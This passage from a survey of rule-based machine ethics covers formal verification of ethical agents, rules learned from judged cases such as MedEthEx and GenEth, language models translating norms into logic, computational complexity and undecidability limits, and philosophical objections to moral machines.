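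In a simplified example, a smart home decides whether to switch off a light. Having the light off is worth 1 because it saves electricity. Poor visibility is worth −10 during the day and evening and 0 at night, when people are asleep. In the evening, switching off the light scores 1 − 10 = −9, so the home leaves it on. At night the score is 1. It is also 1 during the day, because people can see without the light.

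Juno applies every update to a default model, so nothing carries over from the previous context. Two contexts that can hold at once must not give the same outcome different values. Dennis and colleagues use model checking to verify that every context preserves the users' most important values.

A new context can also bring back an old problem. In another of their examples, being awake at night harms the residents and has a utility of −1, while their safety has a utility of 50. If there is a fire and the residents have to wake up to escape, a utilitarian reasoner evacuates them. HERA's Kantian principle also permits this, because the goal benefits the people who are woken. The doctrine of double effect would forbid it, because being awake is now a bad means to a good end. Dennis and Fisher now propose reclassifying the cost of the lights for the home that would not evacuate, but this change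 would not remove the second obstacle.

### Following a policy and having the right one

Dennis and Fisher liken two kinds of property to verification and validation in engineering. Verification means checking whether the developers implemented the system correctly, for example whether it always picks the least bad option according to its policy. Validation means checking whether they implemented the correct system. Dennis and Fisher do this with scenarios in which people already agree on the answer, such as that a house on fire should be evacuated by day and by night.

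A check on the 2019 robot governor shows that a robot can provably follow a code its own designers consider inadequate. The researchers used Asimov's laws as a test code "despite their obvious shortcomings". They had the checker try all the ways in which two or three tasks could compare under the laws, and it confirmed that the robot picked a task that violated the third law, on self-protection, only if every other task violated the first or second.

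In the text of the 2013 aircraft paper, hitting a manned aircraft has rank 4 and damaging one's own aircraft has rank 1, but the printed code reverses the ranks, presumably by mistake. With the ranks in the code, the aircraft whose brakes fail would continue straight towards the manned aircraft. A proof that it always chooses the violation ranked least serious would still succeed, but a scenario test with the expected answer "turn left" would expose the error.

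Neither kind of check covers the sensors. If the planner reports that a field is empty when there are people in it, the aircraft lands on them even though the proof about its beliefs is still valid. ETHICAA adds that an application with ethical concepts in its program still needs review by an ethics committee, because its developers cannot control how people will use it.

Dennis and Fisher also suggest that a system that learns its users' values could represent those values as explicit rules, recheck them against standard scenarios while running, and report any that conflict with common ethical standards.

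### Deontic temporal logic and Formal Raising

Many duties concern the order of events, such as the duty to get consent before acting. Drechsler and Plump describe two recent approaches in *Formal Raising* (2026). In 2025, Priya and Rao combined deontic logic with temporal operators such as "always" and "eventually". A formula in such a logic could state, for example, that anyone who stores personal data is obliged to delete it eventually. Priya and Rao used theorem proving to examine fairness and explainability in a loan-prediction system and in COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In 2026, Ghosh and Smith classified an uncrewed aircraft's actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and used model checking to analyse its behaviour, including in changing contexts.

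Drechsler and Plump want to use formal ethics while training a language model. They build on "model raising", a proposal by Aydin and others to teach values from the start of training instead of adding them afterwards. In Formal Raising, a checker evaluates situations against explicit ethical properties, and developers turn the results into training examples or feedback.

So far, Drechsler and Plump have implemented the part that compares actions, as a small C program. Each property has a priority, for example 100 for protecting life, 50 for truthfulness and 40 for privacy. The program counts each action's violations at every priority level and prefers the action with fewer violations at the highest level where the counts differ. If an attacker asks where someone is, the program prefers lying because telling the truth would violate the protection of life. The program needs no exception for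 such lies, and it still records the lie as a violation. Ethan ranked plans in a similar way thirteen years earlier.

The program also has "hard" rules, which it applies before any priority. In the example policy, non-discrimination is hard and protecting life is not. If the only two available actions are one that discriminates and one that endangers someone's life, the program selects the second. An institution that noticed this problem could avoid it by making both rules hard.

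If two actions violate the same properties, the program reports that the policy does not decide between them, so that a person can choose. This is more transparent than breaking the tie at random, but ties will be common because the program records each violation only as true or false. In the trolley problem, both options endanger life and cause serious harm, so the program would report a tie no matter how many people were on the main track.

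Drechsler and Plump also sketch properties for sequences of actions. One requires authorisation before any dangerous action, and another requires help within two steps of detecting a threat to life. They have not yet trained a model in this way. They consider it unrealistic to verify a large language model's internals with current techniques, and propose specifying its surroundings instead, such as its tool calls and memory operations. A person or program must also translate a real conversation into facts like "this is manipulative", and a mistake in that translation would make the verdict wrong even if the formal reasoning were correct.

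### Extracting the reasons for a verdict

HERA reaches its verdicts with a small model check, which tests whether a model of the situation satisfies a formula expressing the ethical principle. In *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, Lindner and Möllney use the same formula to explain the verdict. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of facts that guarantees the verdict, and a necessary reason is a minimal condition whose failure would reverse it.

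Their example is a trolley problem with one person on each track. Under a "do no harm" principle, an action is permissible if it causes nothing bad. If the agent refrains from pulling the lever, the first person dies and the second survives. Let d₁ stand for this death and s₂ for this survival. Refraining is permissible if

    (bad(d₁) → ¬causes(refrain, d₁)) ∧ (bad(s₂) → ¬causes(refrain, s₂))

Each half can be true in two ways, so there are four possible sufficient reasons. The first person's death is bad, which rules out two of them. The other two are:

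- refraining causes neither the death nor the survival;
- refraining does not cause the death, and the survival is not bad.

The two necessary reasons are that refraining does not cause the first person's death and that the survival is not both bad and caused by refraining. Only the first is also part of a sufficient reason. HERA prioritizes such overlaps because they are short, so it explains that refraining is permissible because it does not cause that death. Pulling the lever is impermissible because the second person's death is bad and pulling causes it.

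Such explanations can leave out an assumption. In these models, refraining is a separate variable that never appears in an equation, so it can never cause anything. The way the programmer represents inaction therefore makes the stated reason for permitting it true in every case. Someone who thinks that letting a person die can be a way of causing the death would not learn from the explanation why HERA reaches a different conclusion.

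Overdetermination causes trouble here too. If pulling the lever killed both people, either death would be a sufficient reason to forbid it, so neither would be necessary. The necessary reasons are statements such as "pulling causes the first death or the second", which are not part of either sufficient reason. HERA then has no short explanation and must use one of the longer kinds.

The method was also slow in Lindner and Möllney's tests. Explaining why refraining is permissible took very little time under "do no harm" but several minutes under double effect on an ordinary desktop computer, because the program lists every possible sufficient reason, and the number of reasons can grow exponentially. They expected faster algorithms to help.

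They also doubt that a principle always supplies the right kind of reason, and cite the philosopher Michael Stocker's example of visiting a friend in hospital. A robot using these principles could truthfully say it came because visiting does no harm, but the friend would expect a visitor to come out of care for them.

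## Where the rules and the facts come from

People wrote nearly all the principles, weights and facts in the systems above. Baum and colleagues' agent is a partial exception, since it learned its priorities from a judge's objections. Other researchers have had programs learn whole rules from judged cases, or used language models to turn ordinary text into rules and facts.

### Learning a rule from judged cases

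Inductive logic programming is a form of machine learning that produces logic programs. The learner receives background knowledge B, positive examples E⁺ and negative examples E⁻, and searches for a set of rules H such that:

- B and H together imply every example in E⁺;
- B and H together imply no example in E⁻.

Dyoub and colleagues recommend the method for ethics because it can generalise from a few examples, which suits a field where judged cases are scarce, and because people can read and correct the result.

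Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, used it to build MedEthEx, a program that advises health workers when a patient refuses a recommended treatment. The health worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Its advice is based on three duties: to avoid harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy. These duties come from a theory of medical ethics that lets one duty override another but gives no procedure for deciding when.

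An ethicist scores each action on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. The program then subtracts the wrong action's scores from the right action's. It learned from four cases:

| Reason for refusing | Treatment | Right action | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| long-standing religious belief | antibiotic that would probably save his life | accept | −4 | −4 | 3 |
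| false rumours about safety | drug that only eases symptoms | accept | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| denial that he has cancer | chemotherapy that adds a few months | try again | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| depression over a facial growth | safe surgery that could transform his life | try again | 0 | 4 | −2 |

In the first case, accepting scores −2 for avoiding harm and trying again scores +2, so the difference is −4. Swapping the two actions reverses all the signs, which turns the four positive examples into four negative ones.

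The learned rule states when action A is preferable to action B. Each clause sets minimum differences:

    prefer(A,B) ← autonomy ≥ 3.
    prefer(A,B) ← harm ≥ −1, good ≥ −3, autonomy ≥ −1.
    prefer(A,B) ← harm ≥ 1, autonomy ≥ −2.
    prefer(A,B) ← good ≥ 3, autonomy ≥ −2.

The first clause covers the religious patient. No negative example has an autonomy difference above 2, so a minimum of 3 excludes them all, and the other duties need no minimum. This clause does not cover the other three patients, so the program adds a clause for each. In words, the health worker should try again only if the refusal is not fully autonomous and would lead to some harm or a large loss of benefit.

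The dilemma has 18 possible cases, combining three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy, and the rule gives an answer for each. The refusal is fully autonomous in nine of them, and in all nine the rule's answer is to accept it, based on one judged case.

Dyoub and colleagues describe MedEthEx as adding up weighted duties, but no weights fit these four judgements, which a list of clauses can express. Let h, g and a be the weights for harm, good and autonomy. The first and third cases require 3a > 4(h + g) and h + g > a, so 3a > 4a and a must be negative. The second and fourth require a > g and 2g > a, so 2a > a and a must be positive.

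Anderson and colleagues planned to try the rule on other dilemmas with the same duties. The rule would fail if two treatments respected autonomy equally but one was much safer and the other much more beneficial, because its third clause ranks the safer treatment higher and its fourth clause ranks the more beneficial one higher. The training cases could not reveal this because avoiding harm and doing good never conflicted in them.

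### GenEth and the five ethicists

MedEthEx had a fixed list of duties, whereas *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) lets an ethicist build the list while entering cases. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the program reports a contradiction, and the ethicist has to add a relevant feature or use a finer scale. The learner starts with a rule that accepts every pair of actions, then raises the rule's minimums until it accepts no negative examples. Whenever this also excludes a positive example, the learner adds another clause.

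One test domain was a car that can take over from its driver. GenEth learned a five-clause rule for it from six cases. Under three of the clauses, an action is preferable if it does better at staying in lane, preventing a collision or preventing imminent harm to people. Under the fourth, keeping to the speed limit is preferable unless this makes harm to people more likely, so the car does not slow down a driver who is rushing a passenger to hospital.

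The first three clauses have no exceptions. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian. Taking control to steer back does better at staying in lane, and leaving the driver alone does better at preventing harm, so the rule ranks each action above the other. Anderson and Anderson expected more cases to refine the rule. Adding this one would force the learner to restrict the clause about lanes, but someone has to think of the case first.

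Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions in a test of GenEth's rules. The questions came from four domains: reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of the 140 answers, 123 (88 per cent) matched the program's, and a majority of the ethicists agreed with the program on every question.

The figure somewhat overstates the program's performance. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. The other four agreed on 95 of 112 answers, or 85 per cent. The program had learned from 60 per cent of the cases in the questions, and a match on those shows only that other ethicists share the trainer's judgement. Agreement was lowest on whether to accept a patient's refusal, the dilemma MedEthEx had addressed. Anderson and Anderson hold that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree.

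### Learned rules for customer service

Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, combined this kind of learning with answer set programming. Company codes of conduct contain words like "honesty" but rarely say what they require in a particular conversation. A trainer therefore enters customers' questions, a chatbot's answers and a verdict on each answer, and a program called ILED revises its rules after every case. The published example begins like this:

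| New case | Verdict | Rule after the case: an answer is unethical if |
|---|---|---|
| calls a product a healthy way to lose weight, without evidence | unethical | it is an answer |
| makes a claim with evidence | acceptable | it lacks evidence |
| says the customer will get fat without the product, which exploits emotions and spreads a false belief | unethical | (unchanged) |
| exploits emotions but spreads no false belief | acceptable | it lacks evidence or spreads a false belief |

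After one case the program condemns every answer, and the second case corrects this. Dyoub and colleagues wanted to teach the chatbot not to manipulate customers through fear or sadness, but in the fourth case the trainer accepted an answer that exploits emotions. The learned rule therefore allows such manipulation as long as it involves no false belief. The rule is short enough for a reader to notice this.

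Dyoub and colleagues ran only a preliminary experiment on a small set of examples and gave no accuracy figures. *A Logic-based Multi-agent System* (2021) extended the approach to monitoring dialogues, using both codes of conduct and real situations. In medicine, METHAD used the principles behind MedEthEx but represented a decision as a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of causally linked factors, instead of a list of clauses.

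Learning also complicates verification, because a proof about an agent's rules may no longer hold once the agent has learned new ones. Costantini (2020) points out in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents* that repeating the full verification after every change may be difficult or impossible. She proposes that agents also check selected properties while running and take countermeasures when one fails.

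These methods don't supply the facts to which the rules apply. For example, ILED can learn that spreading a false belief is unethical, but someone still has to recognise that a particular sentence spreads one.

### Language models as translators

A language model can turn a sentence into facts, and a solver or theorem prover can then check what follows from them. *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2024) presents an early system of this kind, Logic-Explainer. Given a statement such as "I crushed the frog", GPT-3.5 names the moral norm it violates, explains why, and translates the explanation into the logic programming language Prolog. A solver then tries to prove the violation. If the solver fails, the system keeps the facts that contributed to a proof and prompts the model for the missing premises.

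An explanation counts as valid if the solver proves the violation that the model named. The table compares Logic-Explainer with ordinary step-by-step prompting on 166 easy and 145 hard statements. The last two columns show how well each method names the right violation, measured by F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

| | Valid, easy | Valid, hard | Right violation, easy | Right violation, hard |
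|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | 22.9% | 10.3% | 54.5 | 54.1 |
| Logic-Explainer, first attempt | 40.4% | 31.7% | 52.8 | 58.3 |
| After three rounds of repair | 65.1% | 55.2% | 57.6 | 58.6 |
| Humans | | | 85.1 | 83.4 |

Repair made many more explanations valid but hardly improved the model's moral judgements. On average, about 82 per cent of the explanations that remained invalid lacked a plausible premise.

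The solver was also lenient, because it could match different terms if their meanings were similar enough. In the frog example, it matched "pushing force" to "physical harm" with a similarity of 0.82, so it could count even a gentle push as harm.

### Translating a consumer code

Norms, like situations, have to be translated into logic. In *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) had LLMs translate part of an Australian telecommunications code about handling complaints. They compared the output with 52 expert-written rules and counted a match only if both the conditions and the conclusion had the same meaning.

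| Model | Rules produced | Matches | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 57 | 36 | 63% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 47 | 32 | 68% | 62% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 45 | 36 | 80% | 69% |

With the final prompts, the models labelled every obligation, permission and prohibition correctly. Most of the errors were in the conditions. Models added unnecessary ones, left some out, or joined two with "and" where the code meant "or". Some invented conditions, or gave the same fact different names in different rules, which prevents a reasoner from connecting the rules.

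Omissions can be worse. One clause allows a company to close a complaint only if the consumer consents or the company has followed certain other clauses. In simplified notation, part of it should read:

    complaint(X) ⇒ [O] ¬close(X)
    complaint(X), consent(X) ⇒ [P] close(X)

The first rule forbids closing a complaint, and the second makes an exception. One translation included the exceptions but not the prohibition, so although each of its rules was correct, together they never forbade a company from closing a complaint.

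These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes. But the experts' rules are only one reading of the code. Horner and colleagues found that they had missed a duty towards consumers who ask for urgent treatment, so models that included it lost marks. They also cite an experiment in which three experienced coders translated the same provisions of Australia's Copyright Act. Working independently, they agreed on about 3 per cent of rules by meaning. After settling on a common vocabulary, they agreed on 26 to 53 per cent. A better model can't remove this disagreement, because it is about what the law means.

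### When the model supplies the missing norm

In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026) tested whether the choice of logic matters. They gave GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model 103 problems, 47 of them typical of bioethics. Each problem had premises, a conclusion and an explanation linking them. The model translated these into one of four logics, and the proof assistant Isabelle tried to derive the conclusion. When a proof failed, the model could revise the explanation up to three times.

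GPT-4o did best with standard deontic logic, reaching a verified explanation for 77.67 per cent of the problems. Both models did poorly with first-order logic, which has no built-in concept of obligation, although that logic did best on common-sense problems. Two conditional logics designed for cases like Chisholm's led to more syntax errors. Standard deontic logic turns a simple conflict of duties into a contradiction, yet it came first, partly because the model could resolve the conflict in how it worded a premise.

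In one problem, a patient who is severely confused by a high fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. The task is to prove that you ought to give it. In the original explanation, the refusal does not express an autonomous decision, so only the reason to treat remains. Isabelle could not derive an obligation from this. GPT-4o then added the premise that if saving the patient's life matters most and the refusal no longer counts against treatment, you ought to treat.

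This premise closes the gap by stating the moral judgement that the argument was supposed to support. Isabelle can check that the conclusion follows, but not whether the new norm is acceptable. Since the model is given the conclusion in advance, it could repair an argument for a bad conclusion in the same way. The 77.67 per cent therefore measures how often the system completed a proof, not how often it reached the right answer. The repair still has some value because it states the disputed norm in a separate sentence, which a doctor or ethicist can reject.

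A prompt for translating text into logic can also determine the solver's result in advance. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), the model Gemma-4 31B extracts dilemmas from texts and encodes them for the solver Z3. It is prompted to make the competing duties mutually exclusive where possible, with the suggestion that it encode one as a statement and the other as its negation. Z3 will find any such pair inconsistent, even if the people in the text could have fulfilled both duties.

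### Checking the translator

Researchers also test language models by translating their answers into logic. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked three fairly small models to answer three versions of each moral scenario according to a given ethical theory. Gemini-based agents and human annotators translated the answers into modal logic and compared them in pairs. The share of contradictory pairs ranged from almost none to 78 per cent, depending on the theory and scenario.

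Some of these contradictions may not come from the models themselves. The versions described slightly different moral tensions, which can justify different answers, and a translation error can create or hide a contradiction. If the models are this unstable, using them as translators is also a problem, because two descriptions of the same situation could produce different facts and so different verdicts.

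*Principles2Plan* (2025) involves a person before the reasoning starts. A language model proposes specific rules for applying a broad principle, such as beneficence, to a robot's task, and the user refines them. A planner then looks for a plan that achieves the goal and takes the rules into account.

Horner and colleagues report that experienced legal coders manage only four or five pages a day, so reviewing a draft may be quicker than writing one. But a reviewer who checked the complaint rules one by one would have found nothing wrong with any of them, and would have had to go back to the code to notice the missing prohibition.

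## Limits of rule-based ethical reasoning

A machine with correct rules and accurate facts may still fail to reach a usable verdict. The calculation can take too long, there may be no algorithm that can answer the question, or the machine may lack a crucial fact. Critics also doubt that anyone could write a correct set of moral rules. Researchers have tested most of these systems only on their own examples.

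### How long a verdict takes

An agent that carries out plans has to judge each plan as a whole, because an action that does some harm now may be necessary for a much better result later. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) extends several ethical principles to plans and works out how hard each is to check. In its models, every action and fact has a utility, and a harm is a fact with negative utility that holds at the end of the plan.

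| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Difficulty of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | none of its actions is bad in itself | polynomial |
| Do no harm | skipping some of its actions would not remove any of the harms | co-NP-complete |
| No instrumental harm | none of the harms is a means to the goal | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | it meets the two conditions on bad actions and bad means, has a good goal and no bad one, and ends with a positive total | co-NP-complete |
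| Asimov's first law | no other plan would avoid any of the harms | PSPACE-complete |
| Utilitarianism | the agent could not have reached a better final state | PSPACE-complete |

"Polynomial" means that the time needed to solve a problem grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, such as the square. Computer scientists usually treat such problems as practical to solve. To check a plan against deontology, a program reads through it once and looks up the value of each action.

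Deciding whether a plan satisfies "do no harm" is a co-NP-complete problem. In a co-NP problem, a "no" answer has a short proof. Here, the proof is a set of actions whose omission would remove a harm, and a program can check it quickly by simulating the plan without them. To prove that the plan is permissible, the program has to rule out every possible set of actions, and a plan with 30 actions has about a billion. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in co-NP. A fast general method for one complete problem would therefore lead to fast methods for the whole class, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

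PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The last two principles compare a plan with every alternative open to the agent. To prove that a plan fails, one has to show a better alternative, which may have exponentially many steps and so be too long to write down.

There is no simple way to avoid searching through combinations of effects when testing whether something was a means to a goal. Suppose a plan turns on a lamp and lights a candle so that someone can see an object. If we remove only one of these effects, the room is still lit, so we have to remove both to discover that the light was a means to the goal. But always removing every effect of the same kind would fail for a switch that the agent presses twice, because the lamp ends up in the same state with both presses as with neither.

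Lindner and colleagues prove that "do no harm" is hard to check by encoding a logic problem as a plan. Skipping an action sets one of the problem's variables to false, and the harm disappears only if the resulting values solve the problem. The proof fails as printed because no action can remove the harm, but changing one value in one action fixes it.

Deontology looks computationally simple here only because someone has already decided which actions are bad. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) rejects the general claim that deontology is computationally simpler than its alternatives. Rules can require an agent to predict how others will respond, or to reason in a logic that is hard to compute.

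Stenseke also shows how quickly the number of plans grows when actions affect one another and their order matters. Four possible actions give 64 plans, and ten give almost ten million. The analysis assumes that the agent can look up the value of any plan immediately. An agent that can't do this has to estimate probabilities, often with a Bayesian network, a diagram of how events depend on one another. Calculating probabilities in such a network, even approximately, is NP-hard in general. This means it is at least as hard as any problem in NP, the class of problems in which a "yes" answer has a short proof.

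Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". He proposes the Moral Tractability Thesis, that moral behaviour and thinking are limited by what an agent can feasibly compute. A moral theory meant to guide action should therefore not require calculations its followers cannot perform.

The best reply is that these results concern the worst case and exact answers. Stenseke notes that an exponential method causes no trouble if the problem stays small, and the emergency-landing agent in the previous section had only 15 combinations of sites to consider. A simpler language also helps. Stenseke cites a version of defeasible deontic logic, the kind the normative supervisor uses, whose conclusions a program can compute in polynomial time, although its rules can refer only to simple facts and their negations.

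A designer can also choose a less demanding principle. To check that a plan does more good than harm, a program only has to simulate it and add up the utilities, which takes polynomial time. Utilitarianism is harder because it requires proof that no better plan was possible. Stenseke objects that if we settle for less than the best, someone has to decide how much less is acceptable, which is also a moral question.

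### The cost of checking a cause

Principles that mention causes can also be computationally hard to apply. Under the original Halpern-Pearl definition of 2001, checking whether something is a cause is NP-complete if every variable is either true or false. That definition wrongly counted A's loading of B's gun as a cause of a prisoner's death when B never fired and C shot the prisoner. The 2005 version corrected this by requiring more combinations of changes to be tested. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) proved that the correction made the problem D₂-complete. A D₂ problem combines a question of the form "is there a choice that works against every response?" with one of the form "does every choice have a response?"

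The modified definition of 2015 is easier to check. The checking problem is D₁-complete, meaning that it combines an NP question (whether there are suitable facts to hold fixed) with a co-NP question (whether the supposed cause has no superfluous parts). If the cause is a single variable, only the NP question remains, so the problem is NP-complete.

The task is often more practical than these classifications suggest. *Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving* (Ibrahim, Rehwald and Pretschner, 2019) translates the modified definition into a logical formula and gives it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for true and false values that satisfy the formula. If all variables are true or false, a supposed cause can be changed only by reversing each of its variables, which removes part of the search. The paper's program checked causes in models with more than 4,000 variables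 in under five seconds, whereas earlier brute-force methods had handled fewer than 30.

Restricting the models can make checking a cause easier, even in the worst case. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) considers diagrams that engineers use to show how component failures combine into a system failure. In fault trees, checking a cause takes polynomial time under the modified definition but is still NP-complete under the two older ones.

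Both results concern checking a cause that someone has already proposed. An auditor without a proposed cause also has to search for candidates, and this search quickly became slow in Audita.

### Questions that no algorithm can answer

*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) presents a version of the trolley problem. A supposedly reformed villain delivers software to control a railway switch, together with its source code. A robot must detain her if any input could ever make the software send a train towards people working on the track, and release her otherwise. The code determines which choice is right, and the robot can read all of it, but no program can make the right choice for every possible piece of software, however long it runs.

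The proof uses the halting problem. In 1936, Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a tester existed, we could write a program that runs the tester on its own code and then does the opposite of the result. This program would stop only if the result is that it runs forever, so the tester would be wrong about it.

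For any program B with a fixed input, the villain can write switch software that measures the length n of its own input, runs B for n steps, and diverts the train only if B has stopped by then. This software always finishes quickly. It diverts the train on at least one input if and only if B eventually stops, so a robot that always judged the villain correctly could solve the halting problem.

Rice's theorem generalises this to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) treats AI alignment as such a property. An aligned program behaves acceptably on every input, and a universal verifier would have to distinguish aligned programs from all others.

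Stenseke extends the theorem, suggesting that no moral language can be decidable as long as people disagree about what moral terms mean. This does not follow, because two people can define "cruel" differently and each give a definition that a program can check in every case it will encounter.

The main reply to Englert and colleagues is that developers can build systems from a class whose members they can check, so nobody needs a test that works for every program. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) makes this argument and recommends systems designed always to halt. It adds that a system can be checkable without being aligned.

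The villain's software always halts, but the robot's question is still undecidable because the software has infinitely many possible inputs. Developers therefore have to limit the inputs or the memory, as well as ensuring that programs halt. HERA meets these conditions because its models have finitely many variables and no loops, and model checkers usually meet them by examining a finite number of states.

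The robot could also follow a more cautious rule and approve only software that comes with a proof of safety. Englert and colleagues recommend that manufacturers of intelligent machines supply a specification and a proof that a computer can check. Checking a proof is routine even when finding one is not. Under this rule, the robot would never approve dangerous software that violates the specification, but it would reject safe software whose maker could not prove it safe. Englert and colleagues acknowledge that the cases in which a machine must fail may be rare and artificial.

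*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) concludes from the halting problem that a machine cannot determine in advance whether it will find a solution or search forever. But comparing a finite list of options is guaranteed to finish. For other searches, a designer can set a time limit and a default action. Choosing the default takes moral judgement, but the halting problem does not prevent that choice.

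### What the model leaves out

None of these checks tests the programmer's description of the situation. In the vaccination example of Sarmiento and colleagues, the decision to make a vaccine compulsory at first involves a trade-off between personal liberty and collective safety. If a programmer values preventing an outbreak at 10 and the loss of liberty at −3, the total is 7, and the principle of benefits over costs permits compulsory vaccination. If the programmer then learns that many people are allergic and adds severe reactions at −8, the total falls to −1 and the same principle forbids it.

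The total stays at −1 even if most of the allergic people belong to one ethnic group, because the number of reactions is the same. A rule against discrimination could take this into account, but only if the model recorded each person's ethnic group. The machine is also limited to the options in the model, so if these are only "compulsory" and "not compulsory", it cannot propose an exemption for people with allergies.

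Sarmiento and colleagues argue that existing systems are limited mainly because they have no mechanism for establishing causes. Such a mechanism could trace an allergic reaction back to the decision that caused it only if the allergy was already in the model, because it could not discover the allergy on its own.

The verdicts depend just as much on the values assigned to actions. In the plan models of Lindner and colleagues, pushing the man off the bridge has a utility of −1 and pulling the lever has a utility of 0. Deontology forbids the push and permits pulling the lever only because the programmer entered those numbers. Lindner and colleagues deliberately let the programmer decide whether an action's value should match its effects. Their principles also apply only to harms that remain at the end of a plan, so "do no harm" permits a plan that injures someone and later heals them. To forbid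 such a plan, the programmer has to add a permanent fact recording that the injury happened.

A model that predicts the outcome correctly can still give the wrong cause. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues use the example of Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If the model records only who threw and whether the bottle broke, both throws are causes under the 2005 definition. If it also records whose rock hit the bottle, only Suzy's throw is a cause. Both models predict that the bottle breaks, so a programmer who tested only their predictions would not notice the difference.

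Defenders can answer that people also judge from incomplete descriptions, and that readers of an explicit model can at least see that nobody considered allergies. Developers could also run the same principle on several plausible models and have the machine consult a person if the verdict changes. HERA already does something similar for uncertain values by assigning probabilities to several models. Using several models makes a verdict less dependent on one programmer's choices, but it doesn't help if all of them omit a relevant fact.

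### Can rules capture moral judgement?

Some philosophers think that the trouble lies in the rules themselves. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser made this case against autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To make moral decisions well, a machine must match good human moral judgement.
2. A programmed machine can only follow rules.
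3. No set of rules captures good moral judgement.
4. Therefore, a programmed machine cannot make moral decisions well.

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy provides the best-known support for the third premise. According to his view, particularism, a fact that counts in favour of an action in one situation may be irrelevant in another, or even count against the action. Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them. But if you then discover that they stole it from a library, Dancy thinks you have no reason at all to give it back to them, rather than a weak reason outweighed by a stronger one.

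Defeasible rules can represent this example. The rule that a borrowed book should be returned to the lender holds by default, but it loses its force if the book was stolen, just as a promise does if it was made at gunpoint. Horty used his logic of default rules to argue that reasons can depend on context in this way and still come from general principles. The third premise therefore does not follow from Dancy's example alone.

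A particularist can reply that the exceptions never end. For example, you may have a reason to give the stolen book back to the thief after all, if the thief is on the way to return it to the library. A programmer can add this exception, but until someone thinks of it, the program will treat the case as an ordinary theft. Baum and colleagues' agent can add rules when someone objects, which reduces the number of missing exceptions but never eliminates them. Defeasible logic therefore resolves the objection that rules are too rigid, but any finite list of them is still open to the objection that it is incomplete.

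The wording of rules can also make them hard for a program to apply. Stenseke discusses "thick" concepts such as generous and selfish, which both describe and evaluate behaviour. Philosophers disagree about whether the two parts can be separated. If they cannot, a program cannot apply the rule "be generous" by checking a neutral description of the action, because deciding which actions count as generous already requires moral judgement.

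A more practical reply is to reject the first premise for machines with narrow tasks. MedEthEx had only 18 possible cases, so even a particularist could judge each one separately and store the answers in a table, without stating any general principle. The difficulty is then to decide which of the 18 cases a real patient matches, and whether that patient has some important feature that the table leaves out. Limiting the domain works best where the relevant features are few and easy to recognise.

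The second premise is weaker than it was in 2015. A language model runs on a program, but nobody wrote the moral rules that would explain its answers. Particularism is therefore a stronger objection to explicit ethical agents than to systems that learn from examples.

Purves and colleagues make a separate argument that also applies to learning systems. They hold that a machine cannot act for the right reasons even if it always makes the right choice, and compare it to a soldier who obeys the laws of war but enlisted because he wanted to kill. This objection concerns the moral quality of the agent and does not show that a rule-based verdict is wrong, though it would still matter to someone who thinks a decision to kill should come from a person who understands what is at stake.

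### Reasons for building moral machines

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask whether anyone should build machines that reason morally. Machine ethicists usually argue that robots will inevitably enter morally important situations, that moral reasoning would prevent harm, increase public trust and prevent misuse, that machines could reason better than people, and that building them would teach us about morality. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins find none of these reasons convincing. They argue, for example, that engineers can make a machine safe without giving it moral reasoning. They conclude that companies should not sell machines that reason morally until someone provides better reasons.

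In a detailed answer, *Making Moral Machines* (2021), Formosa and Ryan argue that there are strong reasons to continue developing these machines responsibly, and that the debate should be about which machines suit which purposes instead of whether to build any.

In the earlier examples, the floor cleaner needs only a safe design to avoid pushing a toddler downstairs, but an aircraft that has to land when every available site puts something at risk needs a way to rank the risks. A ranking that its designers have written down is easier to criticise than one that results unintentionally from the control software. This is a reason to give some machines explicit priorities, whether or not they count as moral agents.

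### How researchers have tested these systems

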